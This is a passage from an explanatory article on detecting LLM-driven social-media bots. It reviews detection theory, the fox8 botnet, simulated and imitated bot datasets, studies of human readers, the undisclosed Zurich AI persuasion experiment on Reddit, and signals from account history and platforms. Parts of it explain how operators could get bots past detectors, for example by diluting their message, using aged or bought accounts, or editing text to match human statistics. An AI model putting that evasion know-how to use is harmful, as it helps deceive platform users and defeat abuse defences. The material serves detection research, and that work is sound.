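Cyborg accounts, which mix human and bot posts, are harder to detect because the human posts dilute the evidence. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the sample-size argument to partly human text. If a share h of the text is human, a detector needs 1/(1 − h)² times as many samples. That is four times as many posts for an account that is half human, and 100 times as many for one that is 90% human. In the worked example, making half of the posts human lowers the AUC for 100 posts from 0.92 to 0.76.

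That calculation assumes that the human material is ordinary. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) found the exact boundary between possible and impossible detection when somebody can make the best possible changes to an LLM's text. The boundary depends on the word choice that the LLM favours most strongly compared with the human writer most similar to it. If the LLM is R times as likely as that writer to make the choice, changing a share 1 − 1/R of the words can make the two sources identical. That share is 20% when R is 1.25 and 90% when R is 10.

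Once the changes reach this share, no amount of text makes detection reliable, because the altered text follows the same distribution as a real person's. Below it, both kinds of error shrink toward zero as the text gets longer. Chakraborty and colleagues are therefore right that enough text makes a fixed difference detectable, but an opponent who can alter enough of the text can remove the difference.

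Neither side could reach this boundary in practice. The opponent would have to know the exact probabilities behind a person's writing, and the ideal detector would have to know the full range of human writing and how much of the text had been changed. Li and colleagues still used the theory to improve an existing detector, Binoculars, by limiting how strongly any single word can count as evidence of a human author. When they replaced 20% of machine-written text with human passages in random places and set the false positive rate at 5%, this limit raised the share of texts Binoculars caught by 27 percentage points.

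Guessing the amount of human material can also be risky. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) proves that a slight increase in contamination can sharply raise the number of samples needed, and that a test designed for slightly too little contamination can fail completely. The proof uses specially constructed distributions, so such jumps may be rare in real data.

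### Signals other than text

The total variation (TV) bound applies to any kind of data, and the TV in the formula is that of all the data the detector receives. If the detector receives only text, and the text has a TV of 0.05, the detector's AUC can't exceed 0.55. If the platform adds account age, posting times and followers, the bound depends on the TV of the combined data, which is at least as large as the TV of any single signal. For example, if account history alone has a TV of 0.5, the best detector that uses both text and account history has an AUC of at least 0.75, even if the text is useless. Outside researchers have less data than the platform, so they may face a lower limit.

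But detectors can't use every statistical difference. LLMs choose their words using pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. The seed and the prompt together determine the output, and a person would almost never write exactly the same text. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out that if this difference counts, the TV between LLMs and people is close to 1 and the bound rules out nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no program could exploit the difference in a reasonable time without knowing the seed. They proved that the original bound still holds, apart from a negligible correction, for every detector fast enough to be practical.

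### Operators with a message to push

In theory, an operator could reduce the total variation distance (TV) between bots and people to zero on every signal by making each bot behave exactly like an average user. But average users seldom promote one candidate or product, so bots that behaved like them would be of little use to the operator.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) studies a similar problem in radio, where a sender wants to hide a message in background noise. It proves a "square root law", under which the amount of information the sender can safely get through grows only with the square root of the number of transmissions. The worked example behaves the same way. An operator who goes from 1 post to 100 has to cut the average difference per post from 0.2 to 0.02 standard deviations to keep the AUC at 0.56. If the message causes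 that difference, 100 times as many posts deliver only ten times as much of the message.

The comparison is loose because the person listening for hidden messages in the radio problem knows how the noise behaves, while no platform knows exactly how people behave. The radio sender and receiver also share a secret code, which wouldn't help someone trying to persuade the public. How much an operator will water down a message depends on how much losing the accounts would hurt the operator.

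Bots can also get round the problem by copying real people who post about one cause all day, which lets them push their message openly. The accounts that retweeted every post by the Rome candidate were unlike average users, but a devoted campaign volunteer might do much the same. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on genuine users who post as often as bots do, because tests on randomly chosen users make detectors look better than they are.

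Garland's argument also applies to groups of users. The false positive rate within a group is at least the share of bots caught minus the TV between the group and the bots. If committed partisans make up 1% of the 950,000 people on the example platform, and the TV between them and the bots is 0.2, a detector that catches 80% of the bots must wrongly flag at least 60% of the partisans, or 5,700 people. Those 5,700 people are only 0.6% of the platform's human users, so the overall false positive rate could still be very low.

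## What the text of posts still reveals

Researchers have to measure how much bots' posts differ from people's, because they can't work it out from theory. Since LLMs became widely available, researchers have tested how well software and human readers can recognize AI-written posts. Software has done much better, but only after training on plenty of similar text.

### The fox8 botnet

An operator's mistake gave researchers an early chance to study real LLM-driven bots. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, refuses some requests with a stock reply calling itself an AI language model, and by early 2023 some Twitter accounts were posting these refusals as ordinary tweets. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had tweeted it. Of the 100 accounts they checked by hand, about three-quarters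 seemed to belong to people sharing something ChatGPT had written, and the rest looked like bots.

Some of the bots kept linking to the same three websites, which resembled news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites. Yang and Menczer named this group fox8, after one of the sites. Its accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrencies. Botometer, which was trained before ChatGPT came out, caught almost none of them at its usual threshold.

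Yang and Menczer then tried two programs designed to recognise ChatGPT's writing. GPTZero, a commercial product, gave even the tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself a probability close to zero of being AI-written. OpenAI's own classifier gave those tweets high scores, but its scores for the bots' other tweets ranged across the whole scale.

Averaging the OpenAI scores of each account's tweets worked better. Yang and Menczer compared the bots with 1,140 human accounts from older collections, and the best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall, the share of bots that a detector catches, with precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots. The false positive rate was still high, because the people's averages were spread widely around 48.6, while the bots' clustered tightly around 57.7. If both sets of averages followed normal curves, the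 threshold caught about 97% of the bots and wrongly flagged about a third of the people, which matches the reported F1.

The classifier did as badly on ordinary Twitter accounts as those figures suggest. Of 1,986 accounts drawn at random, 815 scored above the threshold. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier scored both "thank you" and "amen" above 60. OpenAI later withdrew the classifier.

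Researchers can learn little about careful operators from the discovery of fox8. All 1,140 accounts had posted the telltale phrase, so the collection leaves out any account in the same botnet that never posted it, and every botnet whose operator checked what the software was posting. Yang and Menczer suspected that many more LLM-driven bots remained undetected and warned that other operators "may not be as careless". Researchers still use the collection because they have few other reliably labeled examples of LLM-driven bots from a real platform.

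### Simulated bots on Reddit

Researchers can also get reliable labels by making the bots themselves. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected a year of discussions from six Reddit news forums and built a simulated copy of the forums. There, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ran 1,000 invented accounts assigned to spread disinformation about American politics and the conflicts in Ukraine and the Middle East while chatting about other news. Qiao and colleagues combined these bots with 1,907 real accounts in a dataset called BotSim-24, then trained eleven existing kinds of detector on part of it and tested them on the rest.

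The only detector that relied entirely on text, a 2019 design, was 50.8% accurate. The same design had been 96% accurate on a dataset from 2015 and 71% on one from 2020. Qiao and colleagues conclude that LLMs write so well that it is "nearly impossible" to distinguish bots from people by their writing.

Their result doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Two-thirds of the accounts were human, so a program that called every account human would have been right 66% of the time. A detector that does worse than this has learned nothing useful, but that may be because the detector was weak. It was a small neural network from before chatbots were common, trained on only about 2,000 accounts. Qiao and colleagues also asked several LLMs to judge accounts by their text. Most were right less than 60% of the time, but GPT-4 Turbo reached 71% after seeing five examples, so the text may have contained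 some evidence.

Detectors that used other signals did better, and one that analysed who replied to whom reached 89.9%. Qiao and colleagues attribute part of that success to a flaw in the simulation. The real users' comments had been recorded beforehand, so no real user ever replied to a bot.

### Learning from imitations of real users

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (June 2026), Mykola Trokhymovych and colleagues gave detectors far more text to learn from. They began with 73,521 real messages by 6,326 users of Reddit and the messaging app Telegram. For each message, they gave an LLM the preceding discussion and a description of the user based on earlier posts, and had it write what that user might have said, at about the same length as the real message. They used two LLMs of different sizes, each with and without examples of how the user had behaved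 in similar discussions. After filtering, they had 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages in 17 languages.

This method avoids two weaknesses of older collections. Nobody has to guess which messages are AI-written, and the real and imitated messages come from the same discussions, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a topic. The Reddit messages date from 2018 or earlier, so none were written with ChatGPT. The Telegram messages are more recent, and bots may have written some of them.

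The team set aside 1,772 users for testing and trained several new detectors on messages from the others. The most successful were multilingual language models, such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, further trained for this task. A simpler detector used measures of grammar and vocabulary. For comparison, the team tested five existing detectors. Some, including Binoculars, need no training examples because they measure how predictable a text is to an LLM. Others had been trained on earlier collections of AI-written posts. The table gives the AUC of six of the detectors, first on the new collection and then on fox8, which none of them had been trained on.

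| Detector | Single messages, new collection | Single messages, fox8 | Whole accounts, fox8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (existing) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OSM-Det (existing) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Detector trained on MultiSocial (existing) | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Grammar and vocabulary (new) | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| mBERT (new) | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (new) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

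On single messages from the new collection, all five existing detectors had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70, while the best new one reached 0.97. Two of the existing detectors did much better on the kind of text they were trained on, where OSM-Det had an AUC of 0.999 and the MultiSocial detector had 0.974. MultiSocial consists mainly of AI rewordings of real posts, and training a detector on rewordings apparently does little to help it detect original replies.

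The new detectors also lost accuracy on unfamiliar text. On single tweets from fox8, the best AUC was 0.72. If the scores are normally distributed, a detector with that AUC and a false positive rate of 2% catches only about 11% of AI-written tweets, so a platform could hardly act on one tweet alone. The detectors may be somewhat better than this, because the test counts every tweet by a fox8 account as AI-written, and Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT wrote them all.

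Scores for whole accounts were much higher, as theory predicts. mBERT's AUC rose to 0.99, and it reached about 0.97 with only 20 messages per account. If those 20 messages had been independent, the AUC would have been above 0.99. Lasting habits particular to each account would produce such a shortfall.

An AUC of 0.99 could make text useful to a platform even when bots are rare. On the example platform, with 50,000 bots and 950,000 people, a threshold that wrongly flags one person in 1,000 would catch about 56% of the bots if the scores for bots and people follow normal curves of the same width. It would flag 28,000 bots and 950 people. Real scores may not fit that assumption. OpenAI's classifier gave people such widely varying scores that many of them scored in the same range as bots.

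Current bots may also be harder to detect than those in fox8. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that the collection predates the present standard of AI writing and that its bots were relatively easy to spot because they had revealed themselves. The human tweets used for comparison are also years older than the bots' tweets and come from general collections, while the bots wrote mostly about cryptocurrency. Hays and colleagues found that such differences can make a detector look much better than it is. The new detectors never trained on fox8, so they could not have learned these differences from it, but averaging over an account magnifies any consistent difference, whatever its cause.

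In the new collection, XLM-RoBERTa performed better on longer messages, with an AUC of 0.92 for messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150. Its AUC was at least 0.93 in every language except Chinese, where it was 0.73.

Better imitations were harder to detect. XLM-RoBERTa's AUC was 0.978 for the smaller LLM's messages and 0.961 for the larger one's. When the LLM could also draw on the user's behaviour in similar discussions, the AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.953. XLM-RoBERTa had trained on messages from both LLMs, with and without this information about behaviour. The AUC of the MultiSocial detector, which had not, fell much further, from 0.81 on the smaller LLM's messages to 0.60 on the larger one's.

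Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that detector developers must keep adding text from the newest models to their training data. Both LLMs in the study date from 2025, and operators can already use stronger ones. The study also leaves out LLMs trained to imitate one person, an approach the team considers too expensive for most large campaigns.

### What human readers notice

People had trouble recognising bots even before LLMs existed, as the 2017 experiment showed. *LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) describes an early test with LLMs on Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. Participants discussed politics with bots that played ten characters, using GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude. There were three rounds, each lasting four days according to a university news release (Wampler, 2024). Participants knew that some accounts were bots, but not how many.

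In one study, participants correctly identified other users as human or bot only 42% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Readers can score that low simply by taking most accounts for people when bots are common. The character a bot played affected people's judgements more than the choice of LLM. The models tested are long out of date, but there is little sign that readers have become better at spotting bots. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, had more than 1,000 people judge posts in discussion threads, and they also did poorly.

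Readers do a little better when they can compare a real discussion with an artificial one. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants correctly identified the conversation between real Reddit users 61% of the time. Their accuracy was about 66% when GPT-4o had written the artificial conversation, but only 56% when Llama 3 70B had. GPT-4o was generally the more capable model, so a more capable LLM does not always sound more human. Participants said the artificial conversations were too polite and formal, with little slang and few personal stories.

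*A Collective Turing Test of LLMs* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of a conversation had no significant effect on how well readers judged it. Unlike software, these readers apparently either couldn't add up many weak clues or stopped looking once they had formed an impression.

People may get better at spotting bots with practice. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a live game in which middle-school pupils voted on which player was an AI. Its statistical model implies that a typical vote at the start of a game was right 61% of the time on the first day and 71% on the second, and accuracy also rose from round to round. Two researchers who judged the games afterwards, and settled their disagreements by discussion, were right about 92% of the time. The pupils could question a suspect, for example about its body or surroundings, which people scrolling through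 a feed rarely do.

### People and software against adaptive bots

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and software detected bots on the same accounts. The bots were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn rewards. They earned rewards for gaining followers and changing opinions, and lost points when a detector suspended them. They learned when to post, whom to follow and what attitude to express, so the study tested behaviour as well as text.

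The data came from an earlier experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots and 225 human recruits. The recruits were supposed to spend at least half an hour a day there for five days and report any accounts they thought were bots. Only 86 took an active part. Nobody told them whether their reports were correct, and they got no better at spotting bots over the five days.

Thirty-eight of the 80 bots were never reported. An account with one report had a 47% chance of being a bot, and an account with four had an 86% chance, so agreement between people was informative where it occurred. La Gatta and colleagues got the best results from human reports by giving more weight to people who had been accurate. A platform would have to audit past reports to do this. With this weighting, the group caught 51% of the bots, and 67% of the accounts it flagged were bots.

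That precision depends on how many of the accounts were bots. The published figures are consistent only if bots made up about half of the accounts scored, which suggests that the researchers left out the inactive recruits. In that case, the group wrongly flagged about 23% of the active people. With the same error rates, it would flag about 26,000 bots and 220,000 people on the example platform.

Detectors trained on older public collections were right at most 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the human group, and one of them labeled every account a bot. La Gatta and colleagues then retrained the detectors on part of the data from the experiment and tested them on the rest. The best single detector was right 72% of the time, and a combination of four reached 78%. Adding the human reports raised this to 80%, but the collection is so small that the gain is about three accounts.

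The bots were trained against software rather than people, which may have given the human group an advantage in the first comparison. Even so, the software overtook the people only after it had seen labelled examples of these bots. The human group never saw any, so the study doesn't show how well people would do with the same training.

### The undisclosed accounts on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich tested AI-written comments on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The team used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta".

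The research summary *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that the team's accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. LLMs wrote the comments, and a researcher checked each one for harmful content before posting it. The team analysed the 478 posts that were not later deleted. Two versions of the AI earned a delta, which users award to comments that change their view, for 17% and 18% of their comments. A third earned one for 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. The summary also reports that users "never raised concerns" that the comments might be AI-written, and takes this as a hint that AI botnets could blend into online communities.

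The users' silence is weaker evidence than it seems. When the forum's moderators told users about the experiment in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to explain that people could discuss the fake accounts in that thread without breaking a forum rule. Someone who had become suspicious earlier might have thought they weren't allowed to say so. The Zurich team also did not ask users whether they had noticed anything, so the experiment shows that the comments were persuasive but not how often people failed to spot them.

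Reddit had meanwhile removed many of the accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) counted 34 in *How Far Did They Go?*, and the moderators listed only 13 as still active when they disclosed the experiment. Reddit's automated spam filters caught the other 21, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief legal officer says the company had no advance warning. The filters therefore seem to have caught 62% of the accounts unaided, but they may have reacted to the accounts' behaviour rather than their writing.

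The writing differed from that of ordinary members. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long, a narrow range for a forum where people can write as much as they like. About three-quarters cited outside sources, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the person they answered. Compared with human replies on the forum, the comments appealed to authority more often, were more confrontational and relied less on personal experience.

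Jaidka and Ahmed studied persuasion, not detection, but a trained detector can combine evidence of consistent habits like these across an account's history. The Zurich accounts averaged about 45 comments each, more than twice as many messages as mBERT needed to reach an AUC of 0.97 on fox8, and each comment was much longer than a tweet. Readers usually saw only one comment from an account at a time.

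### Who wrote a post and who runs the account

Casual readers therefore mostly can't tell bots from people by their text, but software with suitable training data still can. Developers of detectors used to have to catch bots before they could get that data. Now they can avoid part of this delay by producing imitated messages with a new LLM as soon as it comes out. This works less well if an operator trains a private model or uses an LLM in a way that the developers haven't thought of. The drop from 0.97 to 0.72 on single messages gives some idea of how much worse detection can get when bots come from an unfamiliar source, even if they are old and carelessly run.

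These detectors identify AI-written text, not bots, and retraining does not solve that problem. About three-quarters of the accounts that Yang and Menczer checked by hand from their first search had shared ChatGPT's words but seemed to belong to people. Many people now use LLMs to translate or polish what they post, and Trokhymovych and colleagues cite evidence that AI-written text has become much more common on social media since 2022. They advise against using their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

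Suppose 5% of the 950,000 people on the example platform let an LLM write most of their posts, and all 50,000 bots use LLMs too. A perfect detector of AI-written text would flag all the bots and also 47,500 people. Almost half of the flagged accounts would be human, even though the detector classified all the text correctly.

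## What an account's history and behaviour reveal

Text detectors look for AI writing, which many real people now post too. Platforms also have records of when each account was created, who follows it and how it has behaved. If these signals still separate bots from people, the claim that no analysis of a single account can do so is wrong.

### Why history costs more to fake than text

An operator whose bots write badly can switch to a better LLM and have them writing better the same day, but replacing a five-year-old account takes five years unless the operator has a spare one or acquires somebody else's.

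An account's follower count depends on other people. Operators can buy fake followers, but platforms look for those too. TikTok's American company removed 781.4 million fake followers between April and June 2026, according to *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026).

An account's position in the network is harder to fake than its follower count. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, explain this with friend requests on Facebook. An operator decides how many requests a bot sends, but not how many the bot's friends send, unless the operator runs their accounts too. A bot that tries to befriend many real people also collects many refusals, which Facebook can count.

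Posting rhythm is probably the easiest of these signals to fake, since software can post at any hour. The main drawback for the operator is that a bot that keeps to an ordinary person's pace delivers fewer messages. Platforms can also look at more than posting times. *TIES* (2020) describes a Facebook system that learns from the sequence of an account's interactions with other accounts, posts, pages and groups.

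Better text can make some of this history easier to build, though it can't make an account older. People decide whom to follow partly by what an account writes, so accounts as persuasive as those in the Zurich experiment could presumably attract real followers.

### Katyal's test of account history

In a 2026 study, Katyal tried to measure how well a detector can do without text. For each of the 2,432 Twitter accounts, Katyal calculated 24 measures of what Katyal calls account history, including the account's age, daily posting rate, follower numbers, profile completeness and the number of digits in its username. Another 12 measures described the text of the profile and of one post.

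Detectors using these measures had AUCs of 0.977 for account history and 0.830 for text. A detector using both sets reached 0.981, only slightly better than history alone.

Katyal then ran two tests to simulate a bot operator who uses an LLM. In the first, Katyal edited the bots' posts to have about as many links, hashtags and mentions as people's posts, and removed long runs of capitals. In the second, which was harsher, Katyal replaced the bots' text measurements with values drawn from those of real people. The table gives the AUC on 730 accounts that Katyal kept out of training, so the starting values differ slightly from those above.

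| Signals used | Original accounts | Posts edited | Text measurements replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Account history | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

The text detector did no better than chance, as one would expect once the bots' measurements came from real people. Katyal describes its score of 0.466 as well below chance, but on a test this small, guessing would produce a score at least that far from 0.5 about one time in nine.

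The experiment changed only the text of posts, which none of the history measures use, so the detector based on them gave every account the same score before and after. Its constant 0.981 is therefore not evidence that account history resists attack, because any detector that ignores text would have passed the test, however bad it was. The experiment also used no LLM, as Katyal acknowledges.

The comparison with text also puts text detectors at a disadvantage. Katyal's text detector used a single post from each account, and only counts such as the post's length and number of links, not its words. The text detectors that did well on fox8 used many messages from each account.

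A more important question is whether the 0.977 would hold on a real platform. The people in the collection were unusually prominent, and it is easier to tell a bot from a celebrity than from someone with a few hundred followers. Twitter had verified 46% of the people and 1% of the bots, at a time when it gave the badge mainly to well-known people and organisations. The people gained an average of 741 followers a day. On a logarithmic average, which limits the influence of a few huge accounts, they had about 9,800 followers and the bots about 175.

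The labels may also have helped the detector. Reviewers decided which accounts were bots by looking at their profiles, so they may have relied on the same empty profiles and low follower counts that the detector later used. Hays and colleagues found similar shortcuts in other collections.

The accounts date from 2017 and 2018. Twitter, now X, began selling verification badges in late 2022, and Katyal warns that a current detector should rely on the badge much less. But when Katyal removed the badge from this detector, along with the other measures of profile completeness, the AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.980. The fame of the human accounts is a bigger problem, because it also affects their follower counts.

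More than half of the 24 measures describe profiles and names, which an operator can choose freely. These measures mattered less than the ones that are hard to fake. Removing the measures of names lowered performance by about 0.001, while removing the five based on account age lowered it by 0.010, the largest drop for any group.

### Aged, stolen and patiently built accounts

Katyal's tests don't include these kinds of accounts. The detector built without the age measures still had an AUC of 0.971, but this doesn't show how well it would detect them. A detector that has never used age relies on other signals, whereas one that uses age will treat a bought account's age as a sign that it is genuine. The old account may also come with real followers and years of genuine posts.

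Bots may not generally be newer than other accounts. Hays and colleagues cite work by Elmas and colleagues, who tested the common observation that bots are recently created and very active and found that it did not hold in their data.

Some operators now stockpile accounts and let them age. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing. Meta thinks somebody was keeping them until they looked old enough to use in scams, perhaps to sell to others. Dormant accounts are hard to catch with detectors that look for suspicious behaviour, because there is hardly any behaviour to examine.

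The Hindi names of these accounts helped to expose them. Software had apparently made up the names without following the rules of the language, and some were impossible to pronounce. Meta could also see differences from ordinary accounts at registration, though it does not say what they were. A more careful operator would choose better names, but the differences at registration may be harder to fix, and they are visible before an account has any history.

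Katyal suggests detecting bought accounts by looking for sudden changes in behaviour. The study's example is an account that spends six years on a quiet hobby and then six weeks posting coordinated political messages. Its age and follower count would look normal, but a record of its activity over time would show the change. Katyal did not test this idea.

Real people also change their behaviour suddenly. If 1% of the 950,000 people on the example platform took up politics shortly before an election, a detector that flagged every such change would flag 9,500 people. A change of device or location at the same time would be further evidence that somebody else had taken over the account. But people buy new phones and move house, and an account run by the same operator from the start might show no sudden change.

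### What platforms can see

Outside researchers work mostly with public information, such as posts and follower counts. A platform can also see which device and network address an account uses, how it signed up, and what it does out of public view, such as sending friend requests that go unanswered.

Xu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, described how the company used such data. Their system, Deep Entity Classification, scored each account individually, using data on its friends, groups, devices and network addresses, and on whatever was connected to those. For example, an account became more suspicious if its network address had registered many accounts in a short time. The system summarised these connections in more than 20,000 measures per account.

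Xu and colleagues deliberately left out the account's own characteristics. In an earlier experiment, a spam detector had learned to rely on whether an account posted links. It flagged almost every account that did, and spammers could evade it by putting the link inside a picture.

The system learned in two stages. A neural network first learned to condense the 20,000 measures into a short summary, using more than 30 million accounts with rough labels from simple rules, user reports and known attacks. A set of decision trees then learned to turn the summary into a score, using 240,000 accounts that Facebook's reviewers had labelled by hand.

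Xu and colleagues tested the system on 60,000 accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks. Half were abusive, a category that includes hijacked accounts as well as fake ones. A detector that used only each account's own behaviour had an AUC of 0.81, and the full system had 0.90. On a random sample of all accounts, including those that other checks had caught, the full system had 0.981. The 's score thus depends on how many easy cases the test contains, which is another reason to be careful with Katyal's 0.977.

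When the threshold was set so that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive, the full system caught half of the abusive accounts in the difficult test. That implies it also flagged about 2.6% of the legitimate accounts. At the same rates, it would flag about 25,000 bots and 25,000 people on the example platform, where only 5% of accounts are bots.

Facebook must have used a stricter threshold in practice. Over a month, its reviewers checked random samples of the accounts the system flagged, and at least 97% were abusive. Xu and colleagues estimate that the system cut the share of abusive accounts on Facebook from 5.2% to 3.8%, a 27% reduction. A detector that caught 27% of the bots on the example platform with the same precision would flag 13,500 bots and only about 420 people.

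Operators also seemed to have trouble adapting. Facebook had reports of them evading new detectors within hours before the system's launch, but no such reports afterwards. However, Xu and colleagues measured the system's performance over only one month, before LLM-driven bots were common. They also warn that the system has little data to use when an account has few connections or is rarely active, as with the dormant accounts from Pakistan.

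Platforms can still use private signals to catch operators who use AI. In 2026 Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated images to find victims for gift-card fraud. The accounts claimed to be in many different countries, but a small number of devices were linked to a very large number of them, and Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria. An outside researcher could have seen the images and the claimed locations, but not the devices. Convincing content therefore doesn't hide careless infrastructure, though we can't tell from this case how many operators with better infrastructure went unnoticed.

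### What the platforms' figures measure

Meta and TikTok regularly publish the number of fake accounts they remove. TikTok's American company removed 14.6 million between April and June 2026 and stopped another 64.8 million spam accounts from being created. Both numbers are significantly higher than earlier figures, which Hutchinson says could mean either more spammers or better detection.

The number of accounts that Facebook removes varies even more. Meta told a UK parliamentary committee that it had acted against 1.4 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2024 but only 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* attributes such changes to the unpredictable behaviour of the people who create the accounts. The report leaves out millions of sign-ups that Meta blocks every day, and many of the accounts it counts lasted only minutes. The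 totals therefore consist largely of crude attempts and are a poor measure of convincing bots.

Meta also told the committee that, of the fake accounts it acted on in the last quarter of 2025, its software had found 99.9% before any user reported them. This figure excludes bots that neither the software nor any user noticed, so it could stay at 99.9% while the number of undetected bots grew.

Meta's estimate of the share of active users who are fake is more useful. The table combines figures from the trade news site Social Media Today, slides by Xu and colleagues, and Meta's report on its work against disinformation in Europe.

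| Quarter | Estimated share of Facebook's active users |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | 5% |
| January to March 2025 | 3% |
| April to June 2025 | 4% |
| July to September 2025 | 4% |
| October to December 2025 | 5% |

At least in 2021, Facebook could base such estimates on random samples. Its reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day, using hundreds of signals about each. A sample of that size is large enough to measure a share of around 4% to within about 0.3 percentage points. Because the sample was random, it would include bots that Facebook's detectors had missed. Researchers who collect known bots can't get such a sample.

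However, the reviewers still have to recognise those bots. The estimate was about 5% both before LLMs were widely available and at the end of 2025, so it gives no sign that fake accounts have overrun Facebook. But the estimate would also have stayed the same if convincing bots had multiplied and reviewers had mistaken them for people.

The estimates are also not quite comparable, because those for 2020 and early 2025 refer to monthly users and those for the second half of 2025 to daily users. Meta's definition of a fake account covers some harmless ones, such as a personal profile for a pet, and excludes any bot that openly runs under its owner's real name. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it will start using AI to help measure how common prohibited content is. If it does the same for fake accounts, a later change in the estimate could come from the new method.

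These figures don't show how many real people's accounts Meta closed by mistake. The closest figure, from the same 2026 report, is that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People posted hundreds of billions of items in that quarter, so even a rate of 0.05% would mean more than 100 million mistakes. Because the rate is a share of all content, it doesn't show what proportion of removals were wrong.

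### Outsiders' data and the case for pessimism

Most published research on bot detection, whether optimistic or pessimistic, relies on data that outsiders can collect. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* reviews 215 papers from 2019 to 2024 and shows how much detection results vary. Some papers report detectors that are more than 98% accurate, while another reports that up to 29.6% of LLM-driven bots escaped detection. The review notes that such results come from particular benchmarks and controlled experiments.

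Pessimists who use public data may underestimate what platforms can do. When Botometer missed the fox8 accounts, for example, it had no data on the devices that ran them. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that private signals can greatly improve detection of accounts that look human when viewed individually.

Optimists may overestimate how well detectors work because they often test them on bots already caught and, as in Katyal's study, on people unlike ordinary users.

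Platforms could resolve more of this uncertainty than they do. Hays and colleagues point out that platforms keep their detection systems secret and may have reasons to misrepresent how many bots they have. When Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter, the company said that fewer than 5% of the users it could earn money from were bots. Musk said the number was much higher, and outsiders had no reliable way to check either claim. Independent reviewers with access to a platform's private signals could test such a claim by labelling a random sample of accounts, although bots that looked human on every signal would fool them too.

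In August 2026 Meta reported that detection based on behaviour and technical signals was still working, however convincing AI-generated content had become. It had not yet seen operators extensively use AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions on their own. Meta described its present advantage as "real but not permanent" and said it expected such agents to put new pressure on its defences.

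## Detecting coordination between accounts

An operator with a thousand bots has to make each one look human and also keep them from looking alike. The second task is difficult because the bots all promote the same candidate, product or story. Evidence too weak to expose one account can expose a group when pooled, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but only if a detector can work out which accounts belong together.

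Some behaviour looks suspicious only when several accounts do it. Anyone on Twitter may change their username, but in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) found 23 accounts that had taken the same username within five days. The username's earlier owner had become notorious for an offensive tweet about President Obama, and the researchers suspect that somebody was trying to keep the persona alive while avoiding suspension. Anyone who claims that groups will escape detection is predicting that operators will learn to stop leaving traces like this.

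### Linking accounts that act alike

Pacheco and colleagues assume that ordinary users act more or less independently of one another, and treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a trace, meaning some behaviour that accounts in a campaign would probably share, such as retweeting the same posts or using the same images. Leave out accounts that have done too little to compare.
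2. List which items each account used and how often. Give rare items more weight, since two accounts that share an obscure post have more in common than two that mention the same celebrity.
3. Score the similarity of each pair of accounts, for example from 0 for no shared items to 1 for the same mix of items. Link only the most similar pairs, such as the top 0.5%.
4. Treat each set of linked accounts as a suspicious group, and read its posts to find out what it is doing.

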